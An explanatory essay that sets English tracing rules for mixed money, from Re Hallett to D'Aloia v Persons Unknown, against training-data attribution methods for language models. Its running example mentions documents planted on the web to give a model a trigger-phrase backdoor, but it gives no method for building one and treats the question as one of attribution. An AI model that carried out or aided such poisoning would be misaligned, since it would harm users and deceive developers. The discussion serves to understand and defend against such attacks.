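# Attributing a model's behaviour to one contributor's data in a mixed training set: property tracing and machine-learning methods compared

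## What a contributor to a mixed training set would have to show

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from its training data. For a large language model, that data comes from a very large number of people, most of whom never agreed to supply it, and training turns all of it into a single set of numbers. Researchers in training data attribution try to work out which data produced which behaviour. English courts have worked on a similar problem for two centuries. When a dishonest trustee pays several people's money into one account and spends from it, judges use the rules of tracing to decide whose money bought what.

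A novelist and an unknown person might both contribute to the same model's training set. The developer copied the novelist's books without permission. The unknown person put documents on the open web, written so that a model trained on them would misbehave whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The novelist wants to show that the model depends on her books, and perhaps that she should get something in return. The person who planted the documents does not want them linked to the misbehaviour, but the developer, or somebody the model has harmed, does. Both cases need much the same kind of evidence, because someone has to trace the model's behaviour back to one source among millions.

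### How training mixes the contributions

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, plus a fixed recipe for calculating an output from an input with them. The weights start out more or less random. A training example is usually a stretch of text, and the model's task is to predict each next word in it. The loss is a number for how badly the prediction went: it is high when the model gave the word that actually came next a low probability. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, write the loss on one example z as ℓ(z; θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. Training aims to make the average over all n examples small:

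L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(z₁; θ) + ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

Every contributor has a term in that sum, but there is only one θ.

The software lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of examples, it computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers first pretrain the model this way on an enormous general collection of text. They then fine-tune the same weights on a smaller, chosen set, such as example answers to users' questions. A novel would normally be included in pretraining, while planted documents could be included at either stage.

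A toy model with a single weight, w, shows how training combines contributions. The model's output is w. Anna supplies the number 2 for it to predict, and Ben supplies 4. The squared-error losses are (w − 2)² for Anna's number and (w − 4)² for Ben's, and their average is lowest at w = 3. The weight that best fits the combined data is therefore a number neither of them supplied, and no part of it is Anna's.

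Looking at individual training steps doesn't help much either. If w starts at 0 and each step moves it by a tenth of the gradient, Anna's example takes w to 0.4 and Ben's then takes it to 1.12. In the opposite order, Ben's example takes w to 0.8 and Anna's takes it to 1.04. Anna's step therefore moves w by 0.4 in one run and 0.24 in the other. Even in the first run, 0.4 overstates the difference she makes to the final value, because Ben's step alone would have taken w to 0.8, only 0.32 less than the 1.12 they reach together. By contrast, a £50 deposit adds £50 to a bank account whatever the balance was before. A developer who logged every training step would still not have a ledger of contributions, because the size of each step depends on all the steps before it. Real models have billions of weights, and data from unrelated contributors changes the same ones.

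### Presence, retention, causation and share

People who say a model's behaviour "comes from" someone's data may mean any of four things, and they often offer proof of one as proof of another.

A contributor may be claiming only that their data was in the training set. A developer with good records could check this, but it shows very little about the finished model, since later examples can reverse the changes that the data made to the weights.

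Retention is the claim that someone can still get the content out of the model, as when the model continues a passage of the novel word for word. A work can be in the training set without being retained. The model can also retain a passage without the novelist's own file having been in the set, since it may have learned the passage from reviews and fan sites that quoted it. Retention is mostly irrelevant to the planted documents, because a model could misbehave on the trigger phrase even if it couldn't reproduce a single sentence of them.

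Causation is the claim that the behaviour would not have occurred, or would have been weaker, without the data. The plainest test compares two models, one trained on everything and one trained on everything except z. If f is some number that measures the behaviour, and θ̂ and θ̂₋z are the two sets of weights, then the effect of z is

f(θ̂) − f(θ̂₋z)

In the toy model, training without Anna gives w = 4, so her effect on the output is 3 − 4 = −1. Ben's is +1. Retraining a large model once per contributor takes far too much computation. Much of the field therefore consists of methods that estimate the difference without retraining, and influence functions are the best known.

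Even with unlimited computing power, the test would need care. Somebody has to choose f, and it is not obvious how to measure "writes like this novelist" as a number. Somebody also has to choose the unit of data to test. Most methods score single examples, as Deng and colleagues note, but a novelist may have twelve books in the set. Methods that score groups often assume that the effects of the members add up, which can be badly wrong. If two planted documents are each enough to produce the misbehaviour, it persists when either one is removed, so the test gives zero for both. Only removing them together gives the right answer, and the tester has to know that they belong together. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and a difference between one run with the books and one without them may be noise.

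Share is the claim that part of the model, or of its value, belongs to the contributor. This requires dividing the whole, and causal effects don't provide a division. Anna's effect of −1 and Ben's of +1 add up to zero, while the output is 3. Some methods make the shares add up by using the Shapley value, which is a contributor's average added effect over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. If the output with no data at all is 0, this gives Anna 0.5 and Ben 2.5. If it is 1, Anna gets nothing and Ben gets 2. Both calculations are correct, but the split depends on what the model is assumed to have been before anyone contributed, and someone has to choose that assumption. To have a share of the property, the contributor also needs a legal right, not just a share of the effect.

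Each of the cases below, from property law and machine learning, can be tested against these four claims, and few support more than one or two.

### Following, tracing and claiming

Property lawyers distinguish between following, tracing and claiming. Lord Millett gave the standard account in the House of Lords' *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), and the High Court quoted it at length in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), a case about stolen cryptocurrency. Following means keeping track of the same asset as it passes from hand to hand. Tracing means identifying a new asset as the substitute for the old one. If a thief swaps a stolen painting for a car, the owner can follow the painting to the dealer who now has it, or trace its value into the car the thief now has. Claiming is the further step of asserting a right over what the owner has found, whether ownership, a proportionate share, or a charge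 on it for a sum of money.

In *Foskett*, Lord Millett said that tracing is "neither a claim nor a remedy", and Lord Steyn put it in "the realm of evidence". Tracing identifies what a claim could be about, and the claimant must still establish the claim. The legal scholar Whayman gives the example of a vase bought for £100. Tracing establishes only that the vase is now subject to whatever claims the £100 was subject to. If half the money was someone else's, the vase is subject to a proportionate claim, whether or not the buyer committed a breach of trust or some other wrong. Whayman disputes that tracing and claiming can be separated so cleanly. The orthodox view is still the useful one to apply to training data, because a developer looking for the source of a planted behaviour wants to identify it without claiming ownership of anything.

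Tracing provides an odd sort of evidence, though, because the link between a deposit and a later purchase depends partly on what happened and partly on legal rules. Lord Millett pointed out that a bank account contains no money, only a debt that the bank owes to its customer, and that a claimant traces value.

A claimant cannot start tracing without a property right to trace from, which lawyers call the proprietary base. The textbook chapter *Establishing Proprietary Restitutionary Claims* (2024) lists it first among the things a claimant must establish. The right may be ordinary legal ownership or an interest in equity, such as one under a trust. In *Foskett*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson identified the claimants' interest in their money, which came from an express trust, before asking where the money had gone. The right must also continue. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of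 Byers and others v Saudi National Bank* (2023), Lord Burrows treated even a claim against a third party for knowingly receiving trust property as based on the claimant's "continuing proprietary interest".

The base matters because a property right is in principle enforceable against anyone, as the Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2023) explains, while a personal right is enforceable only against someone who has taken on a legal duty. A novelist with a proprietary claim to part of a model could in principle enforce it against a company that had acquired the model and had never dealt with her, unless the company had bought the model in good faith without notice of her claim.

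### Information does not leave its owner

The first difficulty in applying property tracing to data rather than money is that a developer who copies a novel, unlike a thief who takes £100, does not deprive the owner of what was taken.

In *D'Aloia* the judge, Richard Farnhill, explained why crypto-tokens can be property by contrasting them with information. Tokens are rivalrous, meaning that if one person has a token, another does not. Information is not rivalrous, even when it is valuable. For example, one person's knowing the postcode of the court building doesn't stop another from learning it, and the first person loses nothing when the other does. Farnhill answered the objection that a token is just information by saying that the property consists of the data together with the power to make transactions that the system will recognise. A text file comes with no such power, so on that reasoning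 it is not property. The Law Commission likewise does not regard digital files in general, as currently designed, as capable of attracting personal property rights.

Legislation has not changed this. In December 2025 the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* confirmed for England and Wales that a digital thing may be property even if it fits neither traditional category, physical objects or rights enforceable by court action. But the Act removes only that objection, and the objection to treating data as property is different. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Law Commission, when it revised the draft, did not think "pure information" fell within the new category or ever would.

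Even with a proprietary base, the contributor would have trouble following or tracing the data. Following requires an asset that moves, and the novelist's copy never moved. Tracing requires someone to give up the old asset in exchange for a new one. Someone who buys a vase for £100 no longer has the money, but a developer who trains a model on a novel still has the file and can train another model on it. It is therefore hard to call the model a substitute for the file.

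The High Court's decision in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation v Harris* (2013) leaves little room for a contributor to base a tracing claim on copyright, even though copyright is property. Film studios sued the alleged operator of a piracy website and sought injunctions on the basis that assets bought with its income belonged to them. Their counsel compared infringement to the theft of a bag of coins. Mr Justice Newey rejected the comparison because the victim of the theft loses title to the coins, whereas a copyright owner keeps the copyright throughout. An infringer is more like a trespasser, and a landowner does not own the money a trader takes at a stall set up on the land without permission. He added that a claim to the whole proceeds could far exceed the profit and might deter people from lawful activity with a small risk of infringement.

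This is only one first-instance judgment, and it concerned income from piracy, whereas a novelist would be claiming the model itself. She would have had a stronger claim under section 18 of the Copyright Act 1956, which deemed infringing copies to belong to the copyright owner. A novelist who proved that a model was an infringing copy could therefore have sought damages based on its entire value. Lawyers widely criticised the rule, and Parliament repealed it in 1988.

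A proprietary claim remains possible in the narrower case where the person who took the information owed its owner a duty of loyalty. Newey mentioned a case in which a company director had taken part in copying the company's electronic records, and the court ruled that he held the information on the discs on trust for the company. A business whose own director fed its records into a training set might therefore have a proprietary base of a kind. A novelist whose books were copied by a stranger would not have one, because the stranger owed the novelist no such duty.

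Contributors do have rights over what other people may do with data. The law of confidence restrains people who received information in confidence from misusing it, although the information itself is not property, as Farnhill accepted in *D'Aloia*. Data protection law gives individuals rights over the processing of information about them, including access and, in some circumstances, erasure. Copyright restrains copying, so presence and retention matter most, and causation becomes relevant when a court works out the loss. The closest copyright comes to measuring share is an account of profits, in which the court has to separate the profit that the infringement produced from the rest. This remedy entitles the novelist to a sum of money but not to ownership of any part of the model.

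A claimant does not need a property right in the planted documents to bring a claim against their author. The claimant has to show that the documents were in the training set, that they caused the model's behaviour, and who wrote them.

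## A wrongdoer's own money mixed with the victim's: Re Hallett's Estate

The simplest mixture has two contributors, a trustee and the beneficiary whose money the trustee was supposed to look after. English judges were slow to allow tracing even here. Whayman (2021), in *Landmark Cases in Tracing*, explains that before the nineteenth century they worked from the maxim that "money had no earmark". Once a trustee had mixed trust money with other money, nobody could tell them apart, so the beneficiary lost the property right and had only a personal claim against the trustee. Between 1880 and 1915, judges in three cases developed most of the rules that courts now use.

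### The three cases

Henry Hallett was a solicitor who held some Russian bonds for Mrs Cotterill. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Sir George Jessel*, a portrait of the judge who led the appeal, recounts that Hallett sold the bonds without her authority. He put the proceeds, £2,145, into his own bank account, and when he died the account held £3,000. He had paid money in and out in the meantime, so Mrs Cotterill's claim depended on whose money he had spent. The first judge applied the first in, first out rule, which treated much of her money as already spent.

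In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880) the Court of Appeal reversed that decision by two to one. Jessel imagined a man who holds a hundred sovereigns on trust in a bag, adds a hundred of his own, and later takes out a hundred to spend. Because he had a right to spend only his own coins, a court shouldn't listen if he says he took the trust's. Judges therefore presume that a trustee spends his own money first. Mrs Cotterill got a charge on the account for the full £2,145, which put her ahead of Hallett's ordinary creditors.

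That presumption helped her because the money was still in the account. It would have left the beneficiaries with nothing in *In Re Oatway; Hertslet v Oatway* (1903). Oatway, also a trustee, mixed £3,000 of trust money with £4,000 of his own. He bought shares in the Oceana Company for £2,137, squandered the rest and died. The shares fetched £2,475. On the presumption that he spent his own money first, the shares were his, and the trust's £3,000 was in the balance that he later ran down to nothing. Mr Justice Joyce held that a trustee cannot claim the remaining investment as his own and say that the money he wasted was the trust's, whichever withdrawal came first. The beneficiaries got the proceeds of the shares.

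*James Roscoe (Bolton) Ltd v Winder* (1915) limited the victim's claim to the lowest balance the account reached after the money was mixed, now called the lowest intermediate balance. William Wigham had bought a company and agreed to hand over certain debts that its customers still owed. He collected about £455 of them, kept the money in his own account, and by 21 May 1913 had drawn the account down to £25 18s. He later paid in money of his own, and the balance was £358 when he died. The company claimed all of it and got £25 18s. Mr Justice Sargant reasoned that, by the time the balance was at its lowest, Wigham must have spent all his own money and all but £25 18s of the company's. To claim money, you must "put your finger on some definite fund", and the later deposits were a different fund. They could have counted if Wigham had paid them in to replace what he took, for example into a separate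 trust account, but he used this account for everything.

### One account under each rule

Suppose a trustee's account holds £100 of his own money. He adds £100 of trust money, spends £100 on shares, spends £80 on living expenses, and then pays in another £60 of his own. The shares are now worth £150.

| Event | Balance | Trust money in the account if he spends his own first (*Hallett*) | Trust money in the account if it bought the shares (*Oatway*) |
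|---|---|---|---|
| His own £100 goes in | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| The trust's £100 goes in | £200 | £100 | £100 |
| He buys shares for £100 | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| He spends £80 on living | £20 | £20 | £0 |
| His own £60 goes in | £80 | £20 | £0 |

Under *Hallett* the trustee bought the shares with his own £100, and the £80 he lived on came from the trust. The beneficiary can trace £20, the lowest intermediate balance, and the final deposit of £60 does not increase that. Under *Oatway* she can say instead that her £100 bought the shares. Judges in 1903 would have given her a charge on them for £100. The House of Lords has since allowed a beneficiary to take a proportionate share of the asset. Her money paid for all the shares on this view, so she gets the full £150. A charge is still better if the shares have fallen. As Sargant read *Oatway*, the charge covers both the investment and whatever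 remains of the mixed money, so with shares worth £70 she would recover £70 and the £20 in the account. The trustee owes her any shortfall personally, but that debt is worth little if he is bankrupt.

Nothing that happened at the bank makes one column of the table true and the other false. With Jessel's bag, there would be a fact about which coins the man took, and anyone who had marked them could discover it. A bank account is only a debt the bank owes the trustee, and the withdrawal reduced that debt from £200 to £100. Whayman accepts that it is impossible to tell whether a withdrawal from such a mixture is trust money. The judges in *Hallett* and *Oatway* described the same kind of withdrawal in opposite ways, so neither description can be a finding about what trustees usually do. They were deciding who should suffer from the uncertainty, and they chose the trustee because he had created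 it by mixing the money.

A much older and harsher rule rested on the same idea. Under *Lupton v White* (1808), the usual authority for the rule, someone who has a duty to keep another person's property separate but mixes it with his own must show which part is his. If he can't, the other person takes the whole. The court in the American case *Smith v. Sanborn* (1856) quoted Chancellor Kent's limit on the rule, that it goes "no farther than necessity requires". Mixed furniture is easy to sort, so its owners take back their own pieces. In an earlier case, by contrast, a man had mixed his palm-leaf hats with somebody else's so thoroughly that nobody could sort them.

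The old rule, applied in full to the account above, would give the beneficiary the shares and all of the £80. Such a drastic result is unnecessary because the trustee can use bank statements to show how much of the money was his. He can't identify which pounds were his, but this doesn't matter because every pound is worth the same.

### When the trustee leaves enough in the account

If the trustee had stopped after buying the shares, the account would still hold £100, enough to repay the beneficiary, and the shares would be worth £150. Judges disagree about whether the beneficiary could take the shares anyway.

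Rimer (2003), in *Shalson and Others v Russo and Others*, thought that a beneficiary may claim an investment that the trustee made early out of the mixed fund. Otherwise, Rimer said, the trustee may be "left with all the cherries and the victim with nothing". Lawyers have since called this option cherry-picking. Jean-Claude Mimran and his company, who had lost at least $7.5 million to a fraudster, argued for it in trying to trace the money into a motor yacht. Maitland Chambers' case summary, *Peter Shalson & Jean-Claude Mimran & Ors v Onofrio Russo & Ors*, records that they failed because the claim needed a fiduciary relationship, meaning one with a duty of loyalty. Rimer also refused to combine a current account with a deposit account to treat an overdrawn balance as an asset.

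In two other cases that Whayman examines, the judges confined the beneficiary to what was left in the account. In *Re Tilley's Will Trusts* (1967), Mrs Tilley was trustee of her late husband's estate and ran its money through her own account while making herself rich in property. She bought one building for £1,000 when the account contained £179 of trust money, and another for £2,050 after putting in a further £82. But the bank let her run large overdrafts, £22,405 at one point, so she could have bought both without trust money. Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas decided that she had not used trust money, and that her breach of trust "halted at the mixing of the funds". The claimant got half of the money Mrs Tilley owed the trust, and none of the gain on the buildings.

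The court reached the same result in *Turner v Jacob* (2006). Dorothy Turner held £75,000 on trust for her daughter and spent most of it. The lowest intermediate balance was £10,339. She later bought a house for £189,500, mostly with money from the account that held the remaining trust money, and left £49,214 in the account. Mr Justice Patten held that because she had always kept at least £10,339, the daughter's right remained in the account and did not pass into the house.

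Many textbook writers think both decisions are wrong. Others, whom Whayman quotes, consider Patten's reading of *Oatway* more accurate than Rimer's but prefer Rimer's rule because it is fairer to victims. Whayman defends both results by distinguishing failure to keep trust money separate from disloyalty. The first is a breach of trust that justifies a charge for the missing sum. The beneficiary should have to show disloyalty to take the profit as well, and nobody had proved bad faith against Mrs Tilley or Mrs Turner.

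This distinction is sensible, though the judges didn't explain their decisions this way. It still allows the option against a real thief, and it makes no difference to the trustee in the table, who kept spending until only £20 remained and so can't say he preserved the fund.

### Three properties in Bedford

Farnhill (2026) applied the rules to real bank statements in *L&S Accounting Firm Umbrella Ltd v Shiloh Holdings Ltd*. Umbrella employed agency workers, mostly in health care. Its managers, Mr and Mrs Oronsaye, charged customers VAT that they never passed on, and paid about £2.9 million of the roughly £14.2 million Umbrella owed in payroll taxes. They also moved Umbrella's money into their own accounts. In 2022 and 2023 another of their companies, Shiloh, bought three properties in Bedford, which Umbrella's liquidators claimed. An earlier judgment had established that the couple breached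 their fiduciary duties.

Part of the money was easy to follow through the statements. One account held £1.96 when £1.75 million arrived from Umbrella by way of another account, and it was used for little afterwards except passing money on. But Mrs Oronsaye also used her Barclays account for ordinary spending. It received £594,813, of which £581,500 was Umbrella's, and she made three payments from it, totalling £117,115, that the liquidators wanted to trace. The balance had not fallen below £144,000 since the first £150,000 arrived from Umbrella, so the payments were under the cap. Umbrella could therefore treat all three payments as its own money, and treat her other spending as coming from her own £13,313.

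On 23 January 2023 Mr Oronsaye sent £180,000 from his account to the solicitors and received £200,000 into it from another of the couple's accounts. The payment out seems to have come first, and on a strict reading he can't have spent money that had not yet arrived. Farnhill allowed the tracing because the two transfers were obviously steps in one scheme. He relied on a 2015 Privy Council decision that lets a claimant trace even when the payment out came first, if the claimant proves that the steps were coordinated.

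He also adopted Rimer's version of *Oatway* and the view in the textbook *Goff & Jones* that a claimant may choose whichever rule gives the best result against someone who knowingly created the uncertainty. Shiloh's barrister accepted this as the law, so the judgment does little to settle the argument over *Turner v Jacob*.

Umbrella succeeded without a trial. It got the whole of the first property, Unit E, and 90.36% of the third, 6 Vulcan Street. For the second, 38 Water Lane, the judgment gives 90.16% in its opening summary and 90.66% after the tracing analysis. The higher figure is consistent with the amounts involved, since Umbrella's money accounted for £184,468 of the £203,468 total cost.

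The missing portions are payments of £19,000 and £20,250 that went straight to the auctioneers. Nobody could find out which account they came from, and Farnhill held that Umbrella had no claim to them unless it could establish the link. He had just rejected the couple's story that they had honest earnings to spend, and he thought they had fabricated the supporting invoices. He could easily have inferred that the auctioneers' money was Umbrella's as well, but he didn't, because the presumption against the mixer applies only once the claimant has proved that her money went into the mixture.

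### Turning the presumption on a model developer

None of these cases concerned training data, so a contributor who wanted to use the presumption against a developer would have to argue by analogy. The analogy is attractive because the developer mixed the data, knows far more than the contributor about how, and is the only party with the means to retrain the model. If uncertainty about the model's behaviour should count against anyone, it seems fair for it to count against the developer.

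The contributor would still have to prove, without help from the presumption, that their data was in the training set, as Umbrella did with its money. A firm of solicitors that had handled one of the purchases had closed and its records were unavailable, but the liquidators could reconstruct the payments from several banks' statements. A novelist lacks that advantage because the developer often has the only record of what was in the training set. If the developer keeps no record, the data's presence is harder to prove.

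A developer's own list of sources might not settle the matter either. The bank at the centre of *Shalson v Russo* kept a separate ledger for each depositor but pooled their money in its own accounts at a Swiss bank. A liquidator told Rimer that false accounting there was "endemic". The liquidators could tell because the ledgers did not match the Swiss bank's statements. Before relying on a developer's list, a court would want a similar record to check it against, such as a stored copy of the data or the logs of the program that collected it.

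The developer must also have done something wrong to the contributor. Copying a novel without permission may be a wrong, but *Re Tilley* and *Turner v Jacob* suggest that a court will ask which wrong, and whether it was serious enough to justify more than repayment. A developer who took the books from a pirate site knowing what it was looks more like the Oronsayes than one who misunderstood a licence. (A developer who unknowingly collects planted documents has done their author no wrong, so their author could not use the presumption.)

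A duty to keep the data apart is harder to find. Hallett, Oatway and Mrs Tilley each held property for someone else and should not have mixed it with their own. Even for trustees, this duty took time to develop. Whayman describes a period before the 1720s when executors could speculate with an estate's money as long as they could make good any loss. A stranger who copies a book has made no commitment to its author. The analogy is closer where a developer promised to keep the data it received, such as a hospital's records, out of general training. That promise would usually be contractual, though, and the courts treat breach of contract, breach of trust and disloyalty as different wrongs with different remedies. In practice, a duty to keep data separate from a model's other training data is a duty not to train that model on it, because training leaves no separate part to keep.

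Even if the contributor can show all of this, the rules can't be applied without figures. A bank statement gives the amount and date of every entry and the balance after each one. A training log gives nothing equivalent because, as the example of Anna and Ben showed, training steps are not deposits. Nobody can say that a model contains £20 worth of a novel, or that the amount of the novelist's work in it fell to a minimum in March. Without a lowest intermediate balance, the claim has no cap and moves back towards the result in *Lupton v White*, with everything going to the contributor because the developer can't separate its own part.

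A more modest use of the presumption would concern causation. There is no answer to which pounds bought the shares, but there usually is one to whether a model would behave differently without certain books, at least on average over repeated training runs, although finding it is very expensive. A court could therefore require a developer who had wrongfully mixed in the books to show that the model would have behaved much the same without them, and could decide against a developer who failed to do so. This rule would borrow the reasoning of *Hallett* to allocate the burden of proof, without claiming to trace the books into the model. A contributor who established causation this way would still need another argument to obtain a share of the model.

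Even this version suits a dispute between one victim and one wrongdoer. In the cases above, the beneficiary gained at the expense of the trustee or people claiming through him, such as his creditors. A developer, however, mixes a novelist's books mostly with other people's writing, and many of those people may have the same complaint. If each of them could presume that the model's fluent prose came from their own work, the developer would owe the whole of it many times over. The presumption concerns how to treat the mixer, and it gives a court no reason to prefer one victim to another.

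## A pool of many victims' money: D'Aloia v Persons Unknown

When an investment fund collapses, the person who mixed the money has usually spent it or disappeared, so the investors have to compete with each other for what remains. None of them has wronged the others, and the same is true of most contributors to a training set. Lord Millett explained in *Foskett* that a court must treat innocent contributors equally, so an investor can't take a charge for everything she put in, although a beneficiary can do so against a dishonest trustee.

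### One ledger, three answers

Suppose A pays £100 into a fund and then B pays in £100. The manager steals £100. C, unaware of the theft, then pays in £100, and the fund closes with £200. English judges have three rules for dividing that money.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | £0 | £100 | £100 |
| Proportionate sharing | £66.67 | £66.67 | £66.67 |
| Rolling charge | £50 | £50 | £100 |

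First in, first out comes from *Clayton's Case* (1816), which concerned a failed bank. Under this rule, A's money counts as the money the manager stole, because it went in first. In his High Court judgment in *D'Aloia*, Farnhill defended the rule as arbitrary but equally arbitrary for everyone. He also quoted the law professor Andrew Kull, who called it "just a convention", though as good as any other between two innocent people.

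Proportionate sharing treats the investors as victims of the same misfortune, so each gets back the same fraction of what they paid in, here two thirds. It needs only the deposits and the final balance. But it is hard on C, who helps pay for a theft that happened before she invested. Only £100 of A's and B's money was left after the theft, yet together they receive £133.33, and the extra £33.33 comes from C.

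Under the rolling charge, investors share only the losses that occurred while their money was in the fund. If someone withdraws w from a balance of b, every share shrinks by the fraction w/b. The manager took £100 out of £200 before C invested, so A and B each lost half and C lost nothing. If he had stolen another £50 after C invested, he would have taken a quarter of the £200 balance, leaving A and B with £37.50 each and C with £75. This is the lowest intermediate balance rule applied to all contributors at once. It matches losses to risk better than the other two rules, but it requires recalculating every share at every withdrawal.

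The Court of Appeal made first in, first out easy to avoid in *Barlow Clowes* (1991). An investment firm had failed and most of its clients' money had disappeared. The first judge applied the rule, and the early investors appealed. The investors had known that their money would go into a collective fund, so the court did not believe they intended payouts to depend on the order of deposits. Lord Justice Woolf said that judges should start from first in, first out but drop it where it would be impracticable, unjust or contrary to what the contributors presumably intended. Lord Justice Leggatt thought the rolling charge fairer than proportionate sharing, but with so many investors it would have cost so much to calculate that nobody asked for it. The court ordered proportionate sharing. In 2002 Mr Justice Lindsay suggested that lawyers should speak of "the exception that is, rather than the rule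 in, Clayton's Case".

Mr Justice Henderson set out all three methods in *Charity Commission v Framjee* (2014), a case about a charitable trust that did not have enough money to pay the charities it owed. He said a court that departs from first in, first out must normally choose between the other two, and noted that no English court had yet used the rolling charge. A computer could now do the arithmetic for most funds, although somebody would still have to put every transaction in order.

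Of the three, only proportionate sharing could work for a training set, because it doesn't require a running balance. A court or a licensing body could count the words each contributor supplied and divide a fixed sum of money in proportion, so a novel and a spam site of equal length would get the same amount. This might be tolerable for sharing out a settlement, but it would be useless for finding the source of a planted behaviour, since nearly all the responsibility would fall on people who had nothing to do with it. First in, first out at least picks out one contributor, but judges adopted it for cases in which nobody can discover whose money the manager took, whereas somebody's documents in the training set did cause the misbehaviour.

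### Fourteen transfers

In December 2021 Fabrizio D'Aloia, the founder of an online betting business, opened a trading account with td-finan, a scam website that he thought belonged to a large American broker. He lost about £2.5 million in cryptocurrency. When he tried to withdraw some of it, the operators demanded a series of deposits, fees and supposed taxes, and he paid several of them before he realised the site was a scam.

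D'Aloia sued the unknown fraudsters and several cryptocurrency exchanges. By the trial in June 2024, the main dispute was with Bitkub, an exchange in Thailand. Chan and Low, in *Crypto Tracing Stumbles at Trial*, describe the judgment as the first in England on recovering cryptocurrency after a full trial. Until then, they write, courts had generally accepted investigators' evidence about where stolen tokens went, because defendants rarely turned up to contradict it.

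The tokens were USDT, which the company Tether issues and ties to the value of the US dollar. A blockchain, which is a public ledger, records the amount of every transfer and the addresses, or wallets, it moved between. On 10 January 2022 D'Aloia sent 999,987.1 USDT to a wallet that the fraudsters controlled. His expert, Robert Moore, described a chain of fourteen transfers, starting with that one and ending on 21 February, when 400,000 USDT reached a Bitkub customer's wallet. Moore said that 46,291 of those were D'Aloia's.

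Blockchain records could prove that the transfers happened, but not whose tokens they contained, because the wallets along the way also held other victims' money. Moore attributed all 326,868 USDT of the second transfer to D'Aloia, but only 96,022 of the 183,089 USDT in the fourth. From the seventh transfer onwards, he attributed 46,291 USDT of each to D'Aloia, although the totals varied between 333,801 and 581,000 USDT.

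Bitkub's customer had declared an income of less than 30,000 baht a month but withdrew about 33 million baht in three days. Bitkub's systems would have raised repeated alerts and blocked the account, and there was no sign that anyone had investigated properly. Farnhill held that Bitkub could not rely on any defence of good faith. D'Aloia's claim for unjust enrichment therefore depended on whether any of his money had reached the wallet.

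### An expert with several methods

In his report for the trial, Moore said he had used first in, first out, and cited research at Cambridge that applied *Clayton's Case* to stolen bitcoin. Bitkub's barrister tested this on one wallet near the middle of the chain.

| Time | Movement | USDT |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Opening balance | about 781,000 |
| 17 February, 9:18 | In (Moore attributed 96,022 to D'Aloia) | 183,000 |
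| 9:52 | Out | 18,731 |
| 10:00 | In | 5,433 |
| 10:04 | Out | 31,000 |
| 11:01 | In | 500,000 |
| 18 February, 4:58 | Out (the next transfer in Moore's chain) | 400,000 |

First in, first out gives D'Aloia nothing, because about 730,000 of the opening balance was still there when the 400,000 left, enough to cover all of it. Last in, first out also gives him nothing, because the 500,000 that arrived after his money more than covers the withdrawal. Even if Moore was right about the 96,022, a rolling charge would put about 25,700 of D'Aloia's USDT in the transfer. Moore's figure of 46,291 is what remains if both earlier withdrawals come entirely out of D'Aloia's 96,022 and the rest all moves in the transfer. Asked to justify deducting the 18,731, Moore replied that his aim was to identify the fraudsters.

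By March 2024 Moore was saying that first in, first out would be extremely slow and difficult to apply accurately. Less than a week before the trial, D'Aloia's solicitors sent a letter explaining what Moore had done instead. He disregarded any funds already in a wallet and any that arrived afterwards, ignored outgoing payments of 1,000 USDT or less, and looked for the largest outgoing payment that followed. He said in evidence, in effect, that his method was right but he had misnamed it.

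That method didn't produce Moore's own results. Five payments totalling 1,258,121 USDT, more than D'Aloia's entire deposit, left the first wallet before the 326,868 that Moore traced. Moore had also described the last step in two other ways, as looking for the closest match to the amount lost and as taking the next payment of the same size or more. Farnhill tried all three versions, and none led to the 326,868.

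Moore's results also depended on his choice of software. He first used TRM Labs, whose licence did not let him rely on its output in court, and later changed to Crystal Blockchain. The amount he claimed to have traced to Bitkub fell by more than half, and he gave his initial use of TRM Labs as a key reason. Crystal itself let users choose whether to see the next payment or the one closest in size. Moore accepted that nobody knows how criminal groups move their money unless the police make arrests, so he had no independent way to tell which program was right. RPC's *D'Aloia*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the claim against another exchange, OKX, had already failed because Moore came to agree that its wallet had never received D'Aloia's USDT.

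Farnhill's most telling objection was that whose money the fraudsters moved can't depend on which victim pays the expert. Moore linked the 400,000 to D'Aloia's deposit by ignoring the 500,000 that came in later. If the owner of the 500,000 had hired him, he would have ignored D'Aloia's money as part of the opening balance and linked the same 400,000 to the new client, even though the fraudsters moved it only once.

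D'Aloia lost because Farnhill could not rely on Moore's evidence that any of D'Aloia's USDT had reached Bitkub. Farnhill accepted that the customer had received laundered money, and at one point he said it came from the people behind td-finan, but he could not connect her to the fraud on D'Aloia in particular. Both can be true if the same people had other victims.

An expert on training data could easily make Moore's mistake by scoring only the novelist's books for their effect on a model's prose. Those scores might be high, but thousands of other books might score just as high. The expert would also have to explain why they chose a particular attribution method, since different methods give different results.

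### What other methods a court will accept

Bitkub argued that Henderson's three rules were the only ones available, so Moore's evidence should carry no weight, whatever its quality. Farnhill disagreed. He held that, at least in cases of fraud, a claimant may trace by another method if the method treats all innocent claimants and potential claimants comparably and the claimant supports it with proper evidence. Kingsley Napley's *Victims of Fraud Series Part 4* (2025) concludes from the case that experts must explain and justify their method, particularly its fairness to innocent third parties.

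Farnhill relied on *Brazil v Durant* (2015), a Privy Council decision he used again in the Umbrella case. Between 9 January and 6 February 1998, a mayor of São Paulo paid about $10.5 million that he had taken in bribes into an account his son controlled. Between 14 and 23 January, money went from that account to a company called Durant, and from Durant to another company. Some of the bribes arrived after the last payment to Durant, and the payments to Durant must have included money that did not come from bribes. On a strict reading of the accounts, Brazil could not trace the later bribes. The Privy Council held that the order of the steps should not matter if they were part of a co-ordinated scheme.

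This helps a claimant only with the order of events. Farnhill accepted that one person or group had probably controlled all but the last of the fourteen transfers, but D'Aloia still had to show that his money was in them.

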